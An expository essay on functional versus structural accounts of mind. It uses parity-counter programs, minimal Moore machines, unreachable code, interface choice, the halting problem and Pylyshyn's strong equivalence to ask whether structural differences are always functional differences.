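# Functional and Structural Accounts of Mind: Does Every Difference in Structure Make a Difference in Function?

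## What is the dispute between functional and structural accounts of mind?

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what tends to cause it, what it tends to cause, and how it interacts with the other states of the same mind. Material and construction matter only so far as they affect what the state does. As Knox and Wallace (2023) put the broad idea in *Functionalism Fit for Physics*, "matter only matters because of what matter can do". Structural accounts hold that a system's parts, their arrangement and their connections matter too. On some of these accounts, two systems could respond identically to everything and still differ in mind, because the parts of one act on each other in a way that the other's do not.

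Two programs read a stream of ones and zeros and report, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Each keeps a letter in memory, E or O, and switches it whenever a one arrives. The two programs give the same reports for every possible stream. But the second has extra lines that print a warning if the letter is ever anything other than E or O. No stream can cause that, so the extra lines never run. The programs also run on different kinds of processor, one in a phone and the other in a desktop computer. Functional and structural accounts disagree about whether the two programs carry out the same computation. If a vastly larger program could be a mind, they would also disagree about whether it would still be the same mind after somebody added lines that can never run and moved it to a different processor.

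Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, defines a program, to a first approximation, as a list of instructions for carrying out a task on strings of digits. People mostly write programs in languages that no processor can act on directly. A processor's instruction set is the fixed set of basic operations it can perform, such as adding two numbers, copying a number into memory, or jumping to another place in the list if the last result was zero. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote into the operations of one particular instruction set. Because phones and desktop computers often have different instruction sets, the same text can turn into two lists of operations that have almost no digits in common and take different numbers of steps. Unreachable code is any instruction that no input can cause to run, like the warning in the second program. Compilers often delete such code when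 they detect it, but we assume that this one leaves it in.

### Machine tables and causal roles

In *The nature of mental states*, which dates from 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism rather than a physical-chemical state of its brain. His model was the machine table. For every combination of a state and a set of sensory inputs, the table lists the probability of each next state and of each motor output. It defines the states only by their positions in the table, without specifying what they are physically.

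Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, works this through on a machine much like the counter above. It has two states, S1 and S2, and one input, "1". In S1, a "1" makes it emit "Odd" and go into S2. In S2, a "1" makes it emit "Even" and go back to S1. If someone asks what S1 is, the functionalist answers with the table and nothing else:

$$x \text{ is in } S_1 \iff \exists P\,\exists Q\,[\,T(P,Q) \text{ and } x \text{ is in } P\,]$$

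where T(P,Q) abbreviates the two rules just given, with P in place of S1 and Q in place of S2. P and Q might be positions of a gear or voltages in a circuit. The definition requires that there be some such pair of properties and leaves open which.

The rules in the table are conditionals, and they must hold even for inputs the system never receives. Block illustrates this with a bucket of water, which isn't a parity counter even though its states can be matched to the table. If someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice, we can pair its physical condition at the first shout with S1 and the heat it gives off with "Odd", then pair its condition at the second shout with S2 and the heat with "Even". But nothing about the bucket ensures that it would have followed the table if the input had been different. A system's functional organisation therefore has to include counterfactuals. It is the pattern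 of causal relations among the system's inputs, internal states and outputs, including what would happen under inputs it never receives.

David Lewis reached a similar position by starting from the ordinary meanings of mental words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates his method with a deliberately crude theory of pain, in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to end. The method is to replace each mental word in the theory with a variable and assert that there are states related in these ways. Being in pain is then having a set of states that fit this pattern and being in the one that takes pain's place in it. Most functionalists now prefer this approach to the machine table because a machine is in only one total state at a time,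 while a person can have a headache and a belief about the weather at the same time.

Lewis's version leaves open what the word "pain" names. Role functionalists say it names the property of having some state or other that plays the role. Lewis took it to name whatever plays the role in a given kind of creature, which might be a brain state in humans and a circuit state in a robot. Block compares this to "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. So a functionalist can agree that human pain is a particular biological state, while holding that it counts as pain because of its role, which the robot's state also plays.

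Functional accounts allow for multiple realisability, the possibility that one kind of mental state occurs in systems of different physical make-up. Putnam used this possibility to argue against the theory that pain is a brain state. For that theory to be true, there must be a physical-chemical state that can occur in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, but not in anything incapable of pain. Every other psychological state must have its own corresponding physical-chemical state too. If even one psychological state, such as hunger, occurs in both a mammal and an octopus but goes with different chemistry in each, the theory fails. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some such example exists.

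That was a conjecture about biology, and it looks less likely to be right than it did. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that a function restricts what can perform it, and that the restrictions tighten as neuroscience finds more kinds of brain activity to be necessary. *The Multiple Realization Book* concludes that the evidence for widespread multiple realisation is much weaker than philosophers commonly suppose. Neither point shows that multiple realisation is impossible. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, also requires the physical realisers to be "relevantly different" for a case to count as an instance. This qualification matters because two brains of the same species already differ in countless details that nobody cites as evidence for functionalism.

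Even early functionalists gave some weight to a system's parts. One of Putnam's conditions for feeling pain is that a creature must not divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. He added it to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. The condition concerns what a system consists of, though Putnam states it in functional terms.

### Functionalism without computation

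The test case raises two questions, one about a computation and one about a mind, and they may have different answers. Piccinini separates two claims that philosophers often merge. Functionalism is the claim that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to it. Computationalism is the claim that this organisation is computational. Computational functionalism combines the two, and its slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain.

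Functionalism could be true even if the brain does not compute. We can explain an engine by the functions of its parts, such as the camshaft's function of lifting a valve, without saying that the engine computes anything, and the brain might be similar. Conversely, brains might compute even if something other than their functional organisation makes them minds. Piccinini illustrates the confusion between these claims with an argument by Paul Churchland, who took functionalism to be false because the brain does not compute in the way that a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) does. Even if Churchland is right about the brain, his argument counts against one theory of how the brain is organised, not against functionalism.

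A proof that the two parity programs perform the same computation would not by itself show that two larger programs, related in the same way, were the same mind. That conclusion also requires computational functionalism. And a difference in computation would be a difference of mind only if minds consist in computations at that level of detail.

### Four standards of sameness

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "the same" for different relations. It helps to distinguish four, each of which the parity counter can illustrate.

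The loosest standard of functional sameness is that two systems give the same outputs for all possible inputs, which is far stronger than matching on the inputs they happen to receive. Applying it requires choosing an interface, the set of inputs, outputs and interventions that may be used to tell the systems apart. The phone and the desktop computer match perfectly if only the words of a report count as output, but probably don't if the time it takes also counts. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices that people typically consider arbitrary when they describe a physical system as running an algorithm: what its inputs and outputs are, where the system stops and its environment begins, and what its states mean.

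Sameness of state transitions is stricter, since the systems must have corresponding states and move between them in corresponding ways. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, give the example of a parity counter with four states where two would do. Their table amounts to a machine that also tracks whether the number of *zeros* is even or odd, which never affects its output. This machine and a two-state counter have the same outputs for all inputs but different transitions, at least until one merges the states that give the same outputs for every future input, as automata theory does to obtain the minimal machine. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) gives a less artificial example, in which a Turing machine and a universal machine simulating it produce the same output from the same input but pass through different states, in sequences of different lengths.

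Kanai and Ma's construction identifies a system's functional organisation with what remains after the merging. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), they conclude that this is too coarse for consciousness, because it gives a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input history, the same functional organisation as any other device with the same complete behaviour. Their revised version is still functionalist, but it widens the interface so that an experimenter can also disturb the internal mechanisms and observe what happens inside.

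Two systems can share every transition and still differ in algorithm or in causal graph, the pattern of which parts act on which. The four-state counter could be built with two independent switches, one for ones and one for zeros, or with a single dial that has four positions. Both devices have the same table of states, but the first has two parts that never affect each other and the second has only one part. Systems can also share an algorithm and differ in causal graph, since a computer may follow the steps of some process while its circuits have nothing like the connections of the original. This difference matters in integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the power of a system's physical parts to affect one another. Kanai and Ma report an argument by Findlay and colleagues that, on this theory, a computer that stores and runs programs could simulate another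 system with complete functional equivalence and not share its experience.

The strictest standard requires two systems to have the same physical constitution. Kanai and Ma call a system a duplicate of another when it reproduces the relevant physical constitution as well as the organisation, "at the level of description in question". Even this standard requires choosing a level of description, because no two brains or chips match atom for atom. *From Maps to Metabolism (2026)* objects to Kanai's functionalism on the ground that two systems can have the same causal organisation but different physical constitutions. A functionalist will agree, but ask why the constitution should matter.

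| Standard | Do the two parity programs meet it? |
|---|---|
| Same outputs for all inputs | Yes, if timing and heat do not count as outputs |
| Same state transitions | Yes for the states E and O; no for the single steps of the processors |
| Same algorithm or causal graph | The same steps run at the level of the written program; whether the unused lines belong to the algorithm is open to dispute |
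| Same physical build | No |

In *What the Func?*, Guest, Blokpoel and Van Rooij (2026) formally set out possible meanings of "function" and argue that doing so removes the apparent vagueness of multiple realisability. The table suggests that sameness also seems less vague once a standard and an interface are specified, because most of the questions about the two programs then have answers. Which standard is the right one for minds remains a philosophical question.

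### The entailment thesis and radical structuralism

There are two ways to claim that structure always matters, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

- **The entailment thesis:** any two systems that differ in structure also differ in function in some respect.
- **Radical structuralism:** every structural difference between two systems is a difference in their mental or computational identity.

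The word "structuralism" has other, unrelated uses. It was the name of an early school of psychology that tried to analyse experience into elementary sensations. In current consciousness science, it refers to the study of the structure of experience itself, such as the relations of similarity among colours, which is the subject of Kleiner's *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*. Radical structuralism is about how the system that has the experience is built. It is hard to find anyone who defends it under that name. It serves mainly as a limiting case, well beyond the moderate structural view that *some* structural differences matter to mind even when all responses to inputs are the same.

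The entailment thesis does not imply radical structuralism. Someone may grant that moving a program to another processor always changes something functional, even if only the timing of a report by a few nanoseconds, but deny that this makes a different mind. If every functional difference mattered, hardly any two people could share a mental state. Block and Jerry Fodor called this the "damn/darn" problem. Suppose one person says "damn" after stubbing a toe and another says "darn". On a theory that counts every difference in response, their pains are functionally different, and so is every state connected with those pains, directly or indirectly.

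Radical structuralism does not imply the entailment thesis either. One could hold that the unreachable lines make no functional difference of any kind, but that a mind with such lines would still be a different mind because its structure is different. This view is odd but consistent, and if it is true, the entailment thesis is false.

Neither thesis implies the other without a further premise. Functionalists believe that there is no difference of mind without a difference of function. A functionalist who also accepts radical structuralism about minds, the thesis that every structural difference is a difference of mind, therefore has to accept the entailment thesis, that every structural difference is a difference of function. The reverse inference requires the premise that every functional difference, however small, is a difference of mind, and functionalists have no obvious reason to assume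 that.

Whether the entailment thesis is true depends heavily on the interface. If the only inputs are ones and zeros and the only outputs are the reports, the two parity programs are a counterexample. But if someone can also overwrite the note in memory with an X, the second program will print a warning and the first will not. If someone can examine the memory chips with a probe, the presence of the extra lines alone is a detectable difference. If there is no limit on what counts as an input, an output or an intervention, the thesis seems very hard to refute.

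Functionalism holds that systems alike in function are alike in mind. If every structural difference is also a functional difference, then systems alike in function are also alike in structure, so the claim applies only to structural duplicates. A human and an octopus would never count as functionally the same, and neither would two copies of a program that differ by one unused line. This wouldn't show that they differ in mind, but functionalism would no longer give a reason to think them alike. Functionalists also couldn't dismiss any structural difference as irrelevant to function.

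One speaker in *Against functionalism*, a dialogue on an online forum, grants that replacing a neuron with something functionally the same would leave experience unchanged, but suggests that perhaps only another neuron is functionally the same. Some functionalists accept a mild form of this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories which draw their causal roles from detailed psychology may exclude creatures that resemble humans only in rough outline, and that many defenders of these theories do not object to this.

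Piccinini responds by narrowing the notion of function. If function covers every causal relation, he argues, then every physical system has a functional organisation, even an opaque object that takes in light and gives off heat, and the notion is too broad to support a theory of mind. Biologists and engineers use a narrower notion, on which pumping blood is a function of the heart but making noise is merely an effect. But on his account functional organisation also includes a mechanism's components and the spatial relations between them, so some structure counts as part of function. A functionalist who wants to say that octopuses can share mental states with humans has to explain which causal relations count and why, and must then accept that any structural difference affecting those relations is also a functional difference.

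## Does code that can never run make a program different?

Automata theory is the mathematics of machines that move from state to state as they receive inputs. It gives an exact answer for programs like the two parity counters. If the interface consists of a program's ordinary inputs and outputs, code that can never run makes no functional difference, because reducing the program to its minimal machine removes that code. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma build a claim about consciousness on this result. But the result holds only relative to an interface, so whether a piece of code makes a functional difference can depend on who or what sets the interface.

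### Defining a state by its possible futures

Kanai and Ma introduce the idea with a lift controller. The state "doors open at floor 3, with a request waiting from floor 7" might be a pattern of relays in one building and numbers in a microprocessor in another. Each counts as that state because of what the lift would do if someone pressed the close-door button, pressed the alarm, or left it alone until a timer ran out. Two internal conditions are the same functional state if they would lead to the same outputs whatever anybody did from then on.

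The formal version uses a Moore machine, named after Edward Moore, who studied such machines in the 1950s. It has a set of states X, a starting state x₀, a rule δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a rule o that gives the output for each state:

$$S=(X,\,x_0,\,\delta,\,o),\qquad \delta: X\times I\to X,\qquad o: X\to O$$

The interface consists of I, the set of possible inputs, and O, the set of possible outputs. The machine is deterministic and works in steps.

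A history is a finite sequence of inputs, and I* is the set of all histories, including the empty one. Write δ*(x,w) for the state that the machine reaches if it begins in x and receives the history w one input at a time. The complete future behaviour of x is then a function that gives the output after every possible history:

$$b_x(w)=o(\delta^*(x,w))\quad\text{for every } w\in I^*$$

Two states are equivalent if they have the same complete future behaviour, so that no sequence of inputs could ever tell them apart:

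$$x\sim y \iff b_x(w)=b_y(w)\ \text{ for every } w\in I^*$$

A state is reachable if some history leads to it from the starting state. Kanai and Ma define the canonical functional structure of a system, which is its minimal machine, as the quotient of the reachable states by this equivalence:

$$R_S=\{\delta^*(x_0,u): u\in I^*\},\qquad \mathrm{Can}(S)=R_S/\!\sim$$

We form the quotient by dropping every unreachable state and then merging each group of equivalent states into one. The result is still a working machine because equivalent states have the same output and move to equivalent states on any input i. If their outputs differed, the empty history would distinguish them. If some history distinguished the states they move to, the same history with i in front would distinguish the states they came from.

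Every state in the four-state parity counter described earlier is reachable, so merging states is enough to reduce it. Reducing a program with unreachable code also requires removing the unreachable states.

### The theorem and its proof

Kanai and Ma's theorem concerns two deterministic machines, S and T, with the same possible inputs and outputs. Write B for a machine's complete behaviour from its starting state. If the two machines have the same B, their minimal machines are isomorphic:

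$$B_S=B_T\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Can}(S)\cong \mathrm{Can}(T)$$

Two machines are isomorphic if their states can be paired one to one so that the starting states are paired, paired states have the same output, and each input takes paired states to paired states. Such machines differ only in the names of their states.

The proof constructs a third machine from the behaviour alone, using no information about how S or T works inside. Suppose a system has already received the history u. What remains of its behaviour is another function from histories to outputs, which Kanai and Ma call a residual behaviour:

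$$B_u(v)=B(uv)$$

These residual behaviours can serve as the states of a machine. The machine starts in B, the residual behaviour after the empty history. An input i takes it from B_u to B_{ui}, and its output in B_u is B(u), so its behaviour is B.

Every reachable state of S has a history u that leads to it, and we pair the state with B_u. If several histories lead to the same state, S behaves the same way after each of them, so they have the same residual behaviour and the pairing is unambiguous. Outputs and transitions agree, because S and the machine built from B both output B(u) after u, and a further input i takes each to its state for the history u followed by i. Two states of S are paired with the same residual behaviour exactly when they have the same complete future behaviour, that is, when they are equivalent. Merging equivalent states therefore makes the pairing one to one, so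 the minimal machine of S is a copy of the machine built from B. The same argument applies to T, so the minimal machines of S and T are copies of each other.

Unreachable states don't affect the proof, because no sequence of inputs leads to them. Parity has only two residual behaviours, one after an even number of ones and the other after an odd number. Every deterministic program that reports parity and nothing else therefore reduces to the same two states, even if it contains a million instructions that can never run.

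In 1959 Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* published theorems by John Myhill and Anil Nerode about machines that answer only "yes" or "no". Nerode's theorem treats two input histories as equivalent if no continuation would make the machine accept one and reject the other. It follows that the smallest machine with that behaviour has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. Rabin and Scott wrote that they were "not concerned with how the machine is built but with what it can do". *Moore machines duality* (2021) reaches the corresponding result for Moore machines by another route and notes that it gives a normal form, a standard version to which any Moore machine can be reduced.

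Kanai and Ma acknowledge this ancestry. Their new step is philosophical. Canonical functionalism is the view that the functional organisation relevant to consciousness is the minimal machine. If C stands for whatever is relevant to consciousness about a system in a given state, then:

$$b^S_x=b^T_y\ \Rightarrow\ C(S,x)=C(T,y)$$

The theorem shows that functionalists can define functional organisation without relying on an observer's labels for the states. It does not prove that consciousness depends on functional organisation defined this way, so functionalists still need a reason to think that it does. Kanai and Ma also do not claim to know which minimal machines are conscious.

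The theorem also has a consequence that some functionalists will dislike. Since B completely determines the minimal machine, two systems with the same complete behaviour must have the same functional organisation, even if one of them is a lookup table. Kanai and Ma distinguish their view from behaviourism on the ground that B covers every possible history, while observed behaviour covers only a few. That difference is real, but the consequence still holds. In their later paper, they describe the original construction as "analogous to a behavioral criterion".

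### A worked example

Programs P and Q each have a two-bit cell, which can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 (00, 01, 10 or 11 in binary). The cell starts at 0. Each time a bit arrives, the program XORs it into the cell, so a 1 flips the lowest bit and a 0 changes nothing. Both programs print "even" if the lowest bit is 0 and "odd" if it is 1, but Q also has a branch that prints "error" instead if the cell holds 2.

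```
cell = 0
repeat forever:
    if cell is 2, print "error"            (only in Q)
    otherwise, if the lowest bit is 0, print "even"
    otherwise, print "odd"
    read the next bit
    cell = cell XOR bit
```

| Cell | Next cell on 0 | Next cell on 1 | P prints | Q prints | Reachable from 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | even | even | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | odd | odd | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | even | error | no |
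| 3 | 3 | 2 | odd | odd | no |

The upper bit of the cell starts at 0 and no input changes it, so the cell never holds 2 or 3, however long the stream. We drop those two rows. The remaining states print different words, so they don't merge, and P and Q have the same minimal machine:

| State | Prints | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | even | {0} | {1} |
| {1} | odd | {1} | {0} |

P and Q differ in structure but have the same functional organisation under the ordinary interface, so the entailment thesis is false relative to that interface.

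Someone could object to dropping the unreachable states. Merging alone would leave P with two groups, {0, 2} and {1, 3}, but Q with four separate states. It also seems true of Q, but not of P, that if the cell had held 2, the program would have printed "error". Functionalists insist that counterfactuals matter, so they would need a reason to ignore this one.

The counterfactuals in B all start from a state the system can reach, and ask what would happen if different inputs arrived. They are enough to show that Block's bucket of water isn't a parity counter. The counterfactual about Q starts from a state that no input can produce. Kanai and Ma leave such states out because they contribute nothing to behaviour from the starting state, which is correct but may look like assuming the conclusion. Their claim about consciousness has some independent support here, though, because it compares one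 state with another. When the cell holds 0 in both programs, the two have the same complete future behaviour, and we can establish this without deciding whether states 2 and 3 belong to the functional organisation. So the objector needs to explain how a state the system can't reach from its current one could affect what is true of its mind now.

### The same programs with write access

Now suppose that somebody can overwrite the cell between steps. Formally, we add four inputs, W0, W1, W2 and W3, each of which puts the corresponding number in the cell. Neither program has changed, but all four values are now reachable in both. For P, the states still merge into two groups:

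| State of P's minimal machine | Prints | On 0 | On 1 | On W0 or W2 | On W1 or W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | even | {0, 2} | {1, 3} | {0, 2} | {1, 3} |
| {1, 3} | odd | {1, 3} | {0, 2} | {0, 2} | {1, 3} |

For Q, none of them merge:

| State of Q's minimal machine | Prints | On 0 | On 1 | On W0, W1, W2 or W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | even | {0} | {1} | the state with that number |
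| {1} | odd | {1} | {0} | the state with that number |
| {2} | error | {2} | {3} | the state with that number |
| {3} | odd | {3} | {2} | the state with that number |

States 1 and 3 of Q both print "odd", but they respond differently to another input of 1. Q moves from state 1 to state 0 and prints "even", but from state 3 it moves to state 2 and prints "error". A machine with four states can't be isomorphic to one with two. The theorem still holds, because P and Q no longer have the same complete behaviour. W2 makes P print "even" and Q print "error".

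Only some wider interfaces have this effect. If people could write only 0 or 1, the programs would remain functionally the same. If they could write only 3, the programs would differ, because a 1 would then take the cell from 3 to 2. Letting people read the cell but not write to it changes nothing, since the two cells always hold the same number. And if the only output were a lamp that lit up only for "odd", Q would have two classes of state even with full write access. A structural difference becomes functional only if the interface has both an input that can activate it and an output that can show its effect.

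Being able to write to the cell also doesn't expose every structural difference. Suppose program R is the same as P, but with an extra instruction after a jump that always skips it. No number in the cell leads to that instruction, so R and P are functionally the same whatever anyone writes there. A programmer with a debugger, a tool for pausing and altering a running program, could make the processor carry out the extra instruction next. Some software includes functions that nothing in the program calls, so that programmers can run them by hand from a debugger.

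Any machine with any fixed interface can be given an extra state that no input leads to. The new machine has a different structure but the same minimal machine. If a spare state counts as structure, the entailment thesis is false relative to every fixed interface, however wide. Its defenders need an interface that grows with whatever is added, such as "write any value anywhere and inspect everything". If they claim only that for each pair of different systems *some* interface distinguishes them, then saying that two systems differ in function means little more than that somebody with enough access could find a difference between them.

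### Who or what fixes the interface?

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the theorem does not determine which interface to use. Different choices of inputs, outputs, interventions, time scale and coupling to the environment can give different minimal machines. Once the interface is fixed, it determines which states are equivalent. They say that "substantive theoretical commitments enter" in the choice of interface, and that a theory of consciousness has to specify which interactions and interventions matter.

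Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, concede that a system does not select its own interface, which might seem to let the observer back in. They claim only that evidence can show a choice of interface to be wrong. Someone who chooses a boundary, a set of states and a set of interventions predicts certain effects, and experiments may fail to produce them. An engineer who calls a high voltage "0" instead of "1" can't be wrong about the circuit in this way, because relabelling leaves every prediction the same.

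That is a good reply to the charge that every interface is as arbitrary as a label, but it doesn't tell us which interface to use for P and Q. Someone who considers only ordinary inputs will correctly predict that the programs print the same words for every stream, and someone who includes write access will correctly predict that they differ after W2. Ma and Kanai also count it against a choice if it systematically hides stable relations that a rival choice captures. The ordinary interface hides one, between the number 2 and the word "error". But this consideration seems to favour the wider interface in nearly every case, so functionalists need some other reason not to count almost every structural difference as a functional one.

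The same problem arises for brains. Ma and Kanai list several choices, including whether the interventions include optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to activate genetically modified neurons, or only natural disturbances. Two brains could respond identically to anything the senses and the body could send them, but differently to one pattern of firing that only a laser could produce. They would have the same functional organisation if the interface included only natural disturbances, but not if it also included the laser. It is hard to believe that this difference affects what either person experiences while no laser is present, which favours the narrower interface. But drugs and strokes also put brains into states that no sight or sound would produce, and it isn't obvious that a theory of the mind should ignore how a brain responds to them.

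Kanai and Ma restrict the wider interface that they now favour for consciousness to interventions and readouts that belong to the system's own physical organisation, excluding "merely appended machinery" that plays no part in producing its current state. Program Q is hard to classify under this restriction. Q uses its cell at every step, so overwriting the cell looks like a legitimate intervention. But the difference this reveals depends on an instruction that never runs, which looks like appended machinery. Q even checks at every step whether the cell holds 2, which it never does. It is unclear whether Q's response to W2 counts as part of its organisation under their definitions. Kanai and Ma also leave open whether the minimal machine is still unique in general under their enriched structure. The example above avoids that difficulty because each write counts as another input.

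Considering purpose might make the choice of interface less arbitrary. The programmer presumably added the error branch to Q because real memory sometimes fails. On the biological notion of function that Piccinini prefers, the branch could have the function of detecting corrupted memory, much as a fire extinguisher has a function even if nobody ever uses it. Similarly, the aviation software standard DO-178C does not class defensive checks as dead code. If the branch is there to deal with faults, the interface includes faults.

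But a purpose is not the same as a functional role in the theorem's sense. In 2014 a duplicated line in Apple's software for secure connections made one step of a signature check unreachable. The step was meant to help catch forgeries, but deleting it would not have changed which forgeries the software accepted, so it had a purpose and made no difference to what the software did. A functionalist who appeals to purposes would also have to say that two identical branches can differ in function if a programmer added one as a safeguard and forgot to remove the other.

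### Why compilers may delete unreachable code

For ordinary software, the programming language's definition largely determines the interface. It specifies which effects count as a program's behaviour, and a compiler may produce any list of instructions that has those effects. A compiler may therefore delete the error branch, which turns Q into P, because the output stays the same for every stream. The deletion also saves memory, but the definition generally doesn't count such physical side effects as behaviour.

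A different interface can remove this permission. In C, a programmer can mark a variable as "volatile", which means that something outside the program, such as a hardware device, may change it. If the cell is volatile, the compiler can't assume that the cell never holds 2, so it has to keep the branch.

Choosing too narrow an interface can cause practical problems. As a precaution, a program may overwrite a password in memory after its last use. If nothing in the program reads that part of memory again, a compiler may delete the overwriting code because it makes no difference to any output. The password then remains in memory, where an attacker might find it. The operating system OpenBSD provides a function for erasing memory that prevents this deletion. Although the overwriting code can run, the compiler removes it for the same reason it removes unreachable code, which is that any effect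 it has lies outside the interface.

Before deleting Q's branch, a compiler has to prove that the cell never holds 2. It can do so by tracking which bits could ever be 1. A branch that runs only if the square root of 2 is greater than 5 can never run either, but proving that requires information about square roots. Running the program many times can't prove that a line is unreachable, because a line that hasn't run yet may run later. When compilers can't prove that code is unreachable, they leave it in.

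### Why no procedure can find all of it

For a machine with finitely many states, a simple method always finds the unreachable ones. It starts a list with the starting state, then keeps adding every state that a single input leads to from a listed state, until nothing new appears. Any state not on the list is unreachable. Rabin and Scott showed that related questions about finite automata are also decidable, including whether a machine accepts any input and whether two machines accept the same inputs.

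No such method exists for programs in general, which can use as much memory as they need. The reason is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the proof that no procedure solves this problem in every case. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's result is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's result, which contradicts the assumption that H is right in every case.

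For any program p and input a, we can write a new program that runs p on a and then prints "error". That print instruction is reachable if and only if p halts on a. A procedure that correctly classified every instruction in every program as reachable or unreachable would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If an instruction is reachable, we can eventually find this out by trying more and more inputs for more and more steps, but if it is unreachable, the search may go on forever without showing it. Compilers can still recognise a great deal of unreachable code, but no compiler can recognise all of it.

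Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to behaviour. If a property depends only on a program's complete input-output behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. Two such properties are printing "error" for at least one input and having the same complete behaviour as P. No procedure can therefore determine, for every program, whether it reduces to the two-state parity counter. Rice's theorem does not directly cover whether a program contains unreachable code, because P and Q have the same behaviour and only Q contains any. That question needs the separate argument from the halting problem.

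A real computer has finite memory, so the listing method would work on it in principle, but it quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. One kilobyte contains 8,192 bits and can be in 2^8192 states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. So even for a small device, proofs about unreachable code usually have to use some regularity in the program, such as the fact that no input changes the upper bit of Q's cell.

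Functional sameness is still determinate. Given a fixed interface, any two programs either give the same outputs for every possible history or give different outputs for at least one, even if nobody can find out which. Functionalists can accept that two enormous programs might have the same functional organisation without anyone being able to prove it. But they can't offer the minimal machine as a general test for sameness of mind, because there is no general way to compute it for programs with unlimited memory.

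## Is it the same computation on a different instruction set?

The two parity programs also ran on processors with different instruction sets. Parity is too simple to show how much this can matter, so a better example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two positive whole numbers exactly. Given x and y, we divide y by x and find the remainder. If it is zero, the answer is x. Otherwise, we replace y with x and x with the remainder, then repeat.

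### One routine on two processors

Suppose one processor, the Divider, has an instruction for finding a remainder, and another, the Subtracter, must use subtraction, comparison and swapping instead. Both work on registers, storage slots in the processor that each hold one number. The programs start with x in r1 and y in r2, and leave the answer in r1.

```
Divider                              Subtracter
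1  r3 = remainder of r2 / r1         1  if r2 < r1, go to 4
2  if r3 = 0, stop                   2  r2 = r2 - r1
3  r2 = r1                           3  go to 1
4  r1 = r3                           4  if r2 = 0, stop
5  go to 1                           5  swap r1 and r2
                                     6  go to 1
```

| | Divider | Subtracter |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 3 | 2 |
| Answer for 6 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
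| Successive contents of r2 for 6 and 21 | 21, 6 | 21, 15, 9, 3, 6, 3, 0 |
| Instructions carried out for 6 and 21 | 7 | 21 |
| Instructions carried out for 6 and 6,003 | 7 | 3,012 |

The Divider takes seven steps for both pairs because each pair needs only two rounds. The Subtracter must subtract 6 from 6,003 a thousand times.

Real phones and desktop computers differ less than this. Many desktop processors produce the remainder whenever they divide. Most phone processors can divide but have no instruction for the remainder, so the compiled program divides, multiplies the quotient by the divisor, and subtracts the result from the original number. This adds a fixed number of operations to each round, whatever the values are.

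The Divider and the Subtracter give the same output for every pair of numbers that fits in their registers, if we don't count time as output. Their state transitions differ, since the Divider never holds 15 or 9. But if we look only at the start of each round, both hold 6 and 21, then 3 and 6. Their causal graphs and physical construction also differ. It is harder to say whether they follow the same algorithm.

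### Functional architecture

In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr proposed explaining information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical device. For example, a cash register adds prices because shops charge the total for several items. It might add decimal digits and carry, and it might use gears or circuits. Cooper and Peebles (2015) argue for giving the algorithmic level a privileged role, because theories of cognition still rely so heavily on information-processing models.

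An instruction set doesn't fit neatly into Marr's scheme. It isn't an algorithm, and it isn't a physical property, since Intel and AMD make chips with largely the same instruction set but different circuits. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) describes schemes parallel to Marr's that Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson devised for cognitive architectures, the mental counterpart of an instruction set. Pylyshyn's is the most relevant to the two processors.

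A system's functional architecture consists of its basic operations and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. Pylyshyn illustrates this idea with a calculator in *What is Cognitive Science?*. If the printing is faint, the explanation is physical. If logarithms take longer for large numbers than for small ones, the explanation is the algorithm. But if the last digit is sometimes off by one, the explanation depends on the size of the registers, which can be the same in calculators with very different physical parts.

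Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. The Divider and the Subtracter are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

Pylyshyn wants strong equivalence because he wants a model of the mind to explain how people produce their behaviour, and a program can match that behaviour by a completely different method. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, he argues that every algorithm presupposes some architecture. A machine can run an algorithm directly only if it has a basic operation for each of the algorithm's elementary steps. Hash lookup, for example, uses a word to calculate where its entry is in memory, so the number of steps hardly depends on the number of entries. A Turing machine can imitate this, but it has to move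 along a tape one cell at a time, and Pylyshyn says that the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of entries. It gets the same answers, but he doesn't think it directly executes the same algorithm.

Pylyshyn turns this into a test he calls complexity equivalence. Two programs pass if the time or other resources they use vary in the same way with their inputs. A fixed sequence of instructions can count as a single operation, but a loop that runs longer on some inputs can't. The phone and desktop versions of Euclid's method pass if we treat division as taking a fixed time, while the Subtracter's version fails. He treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

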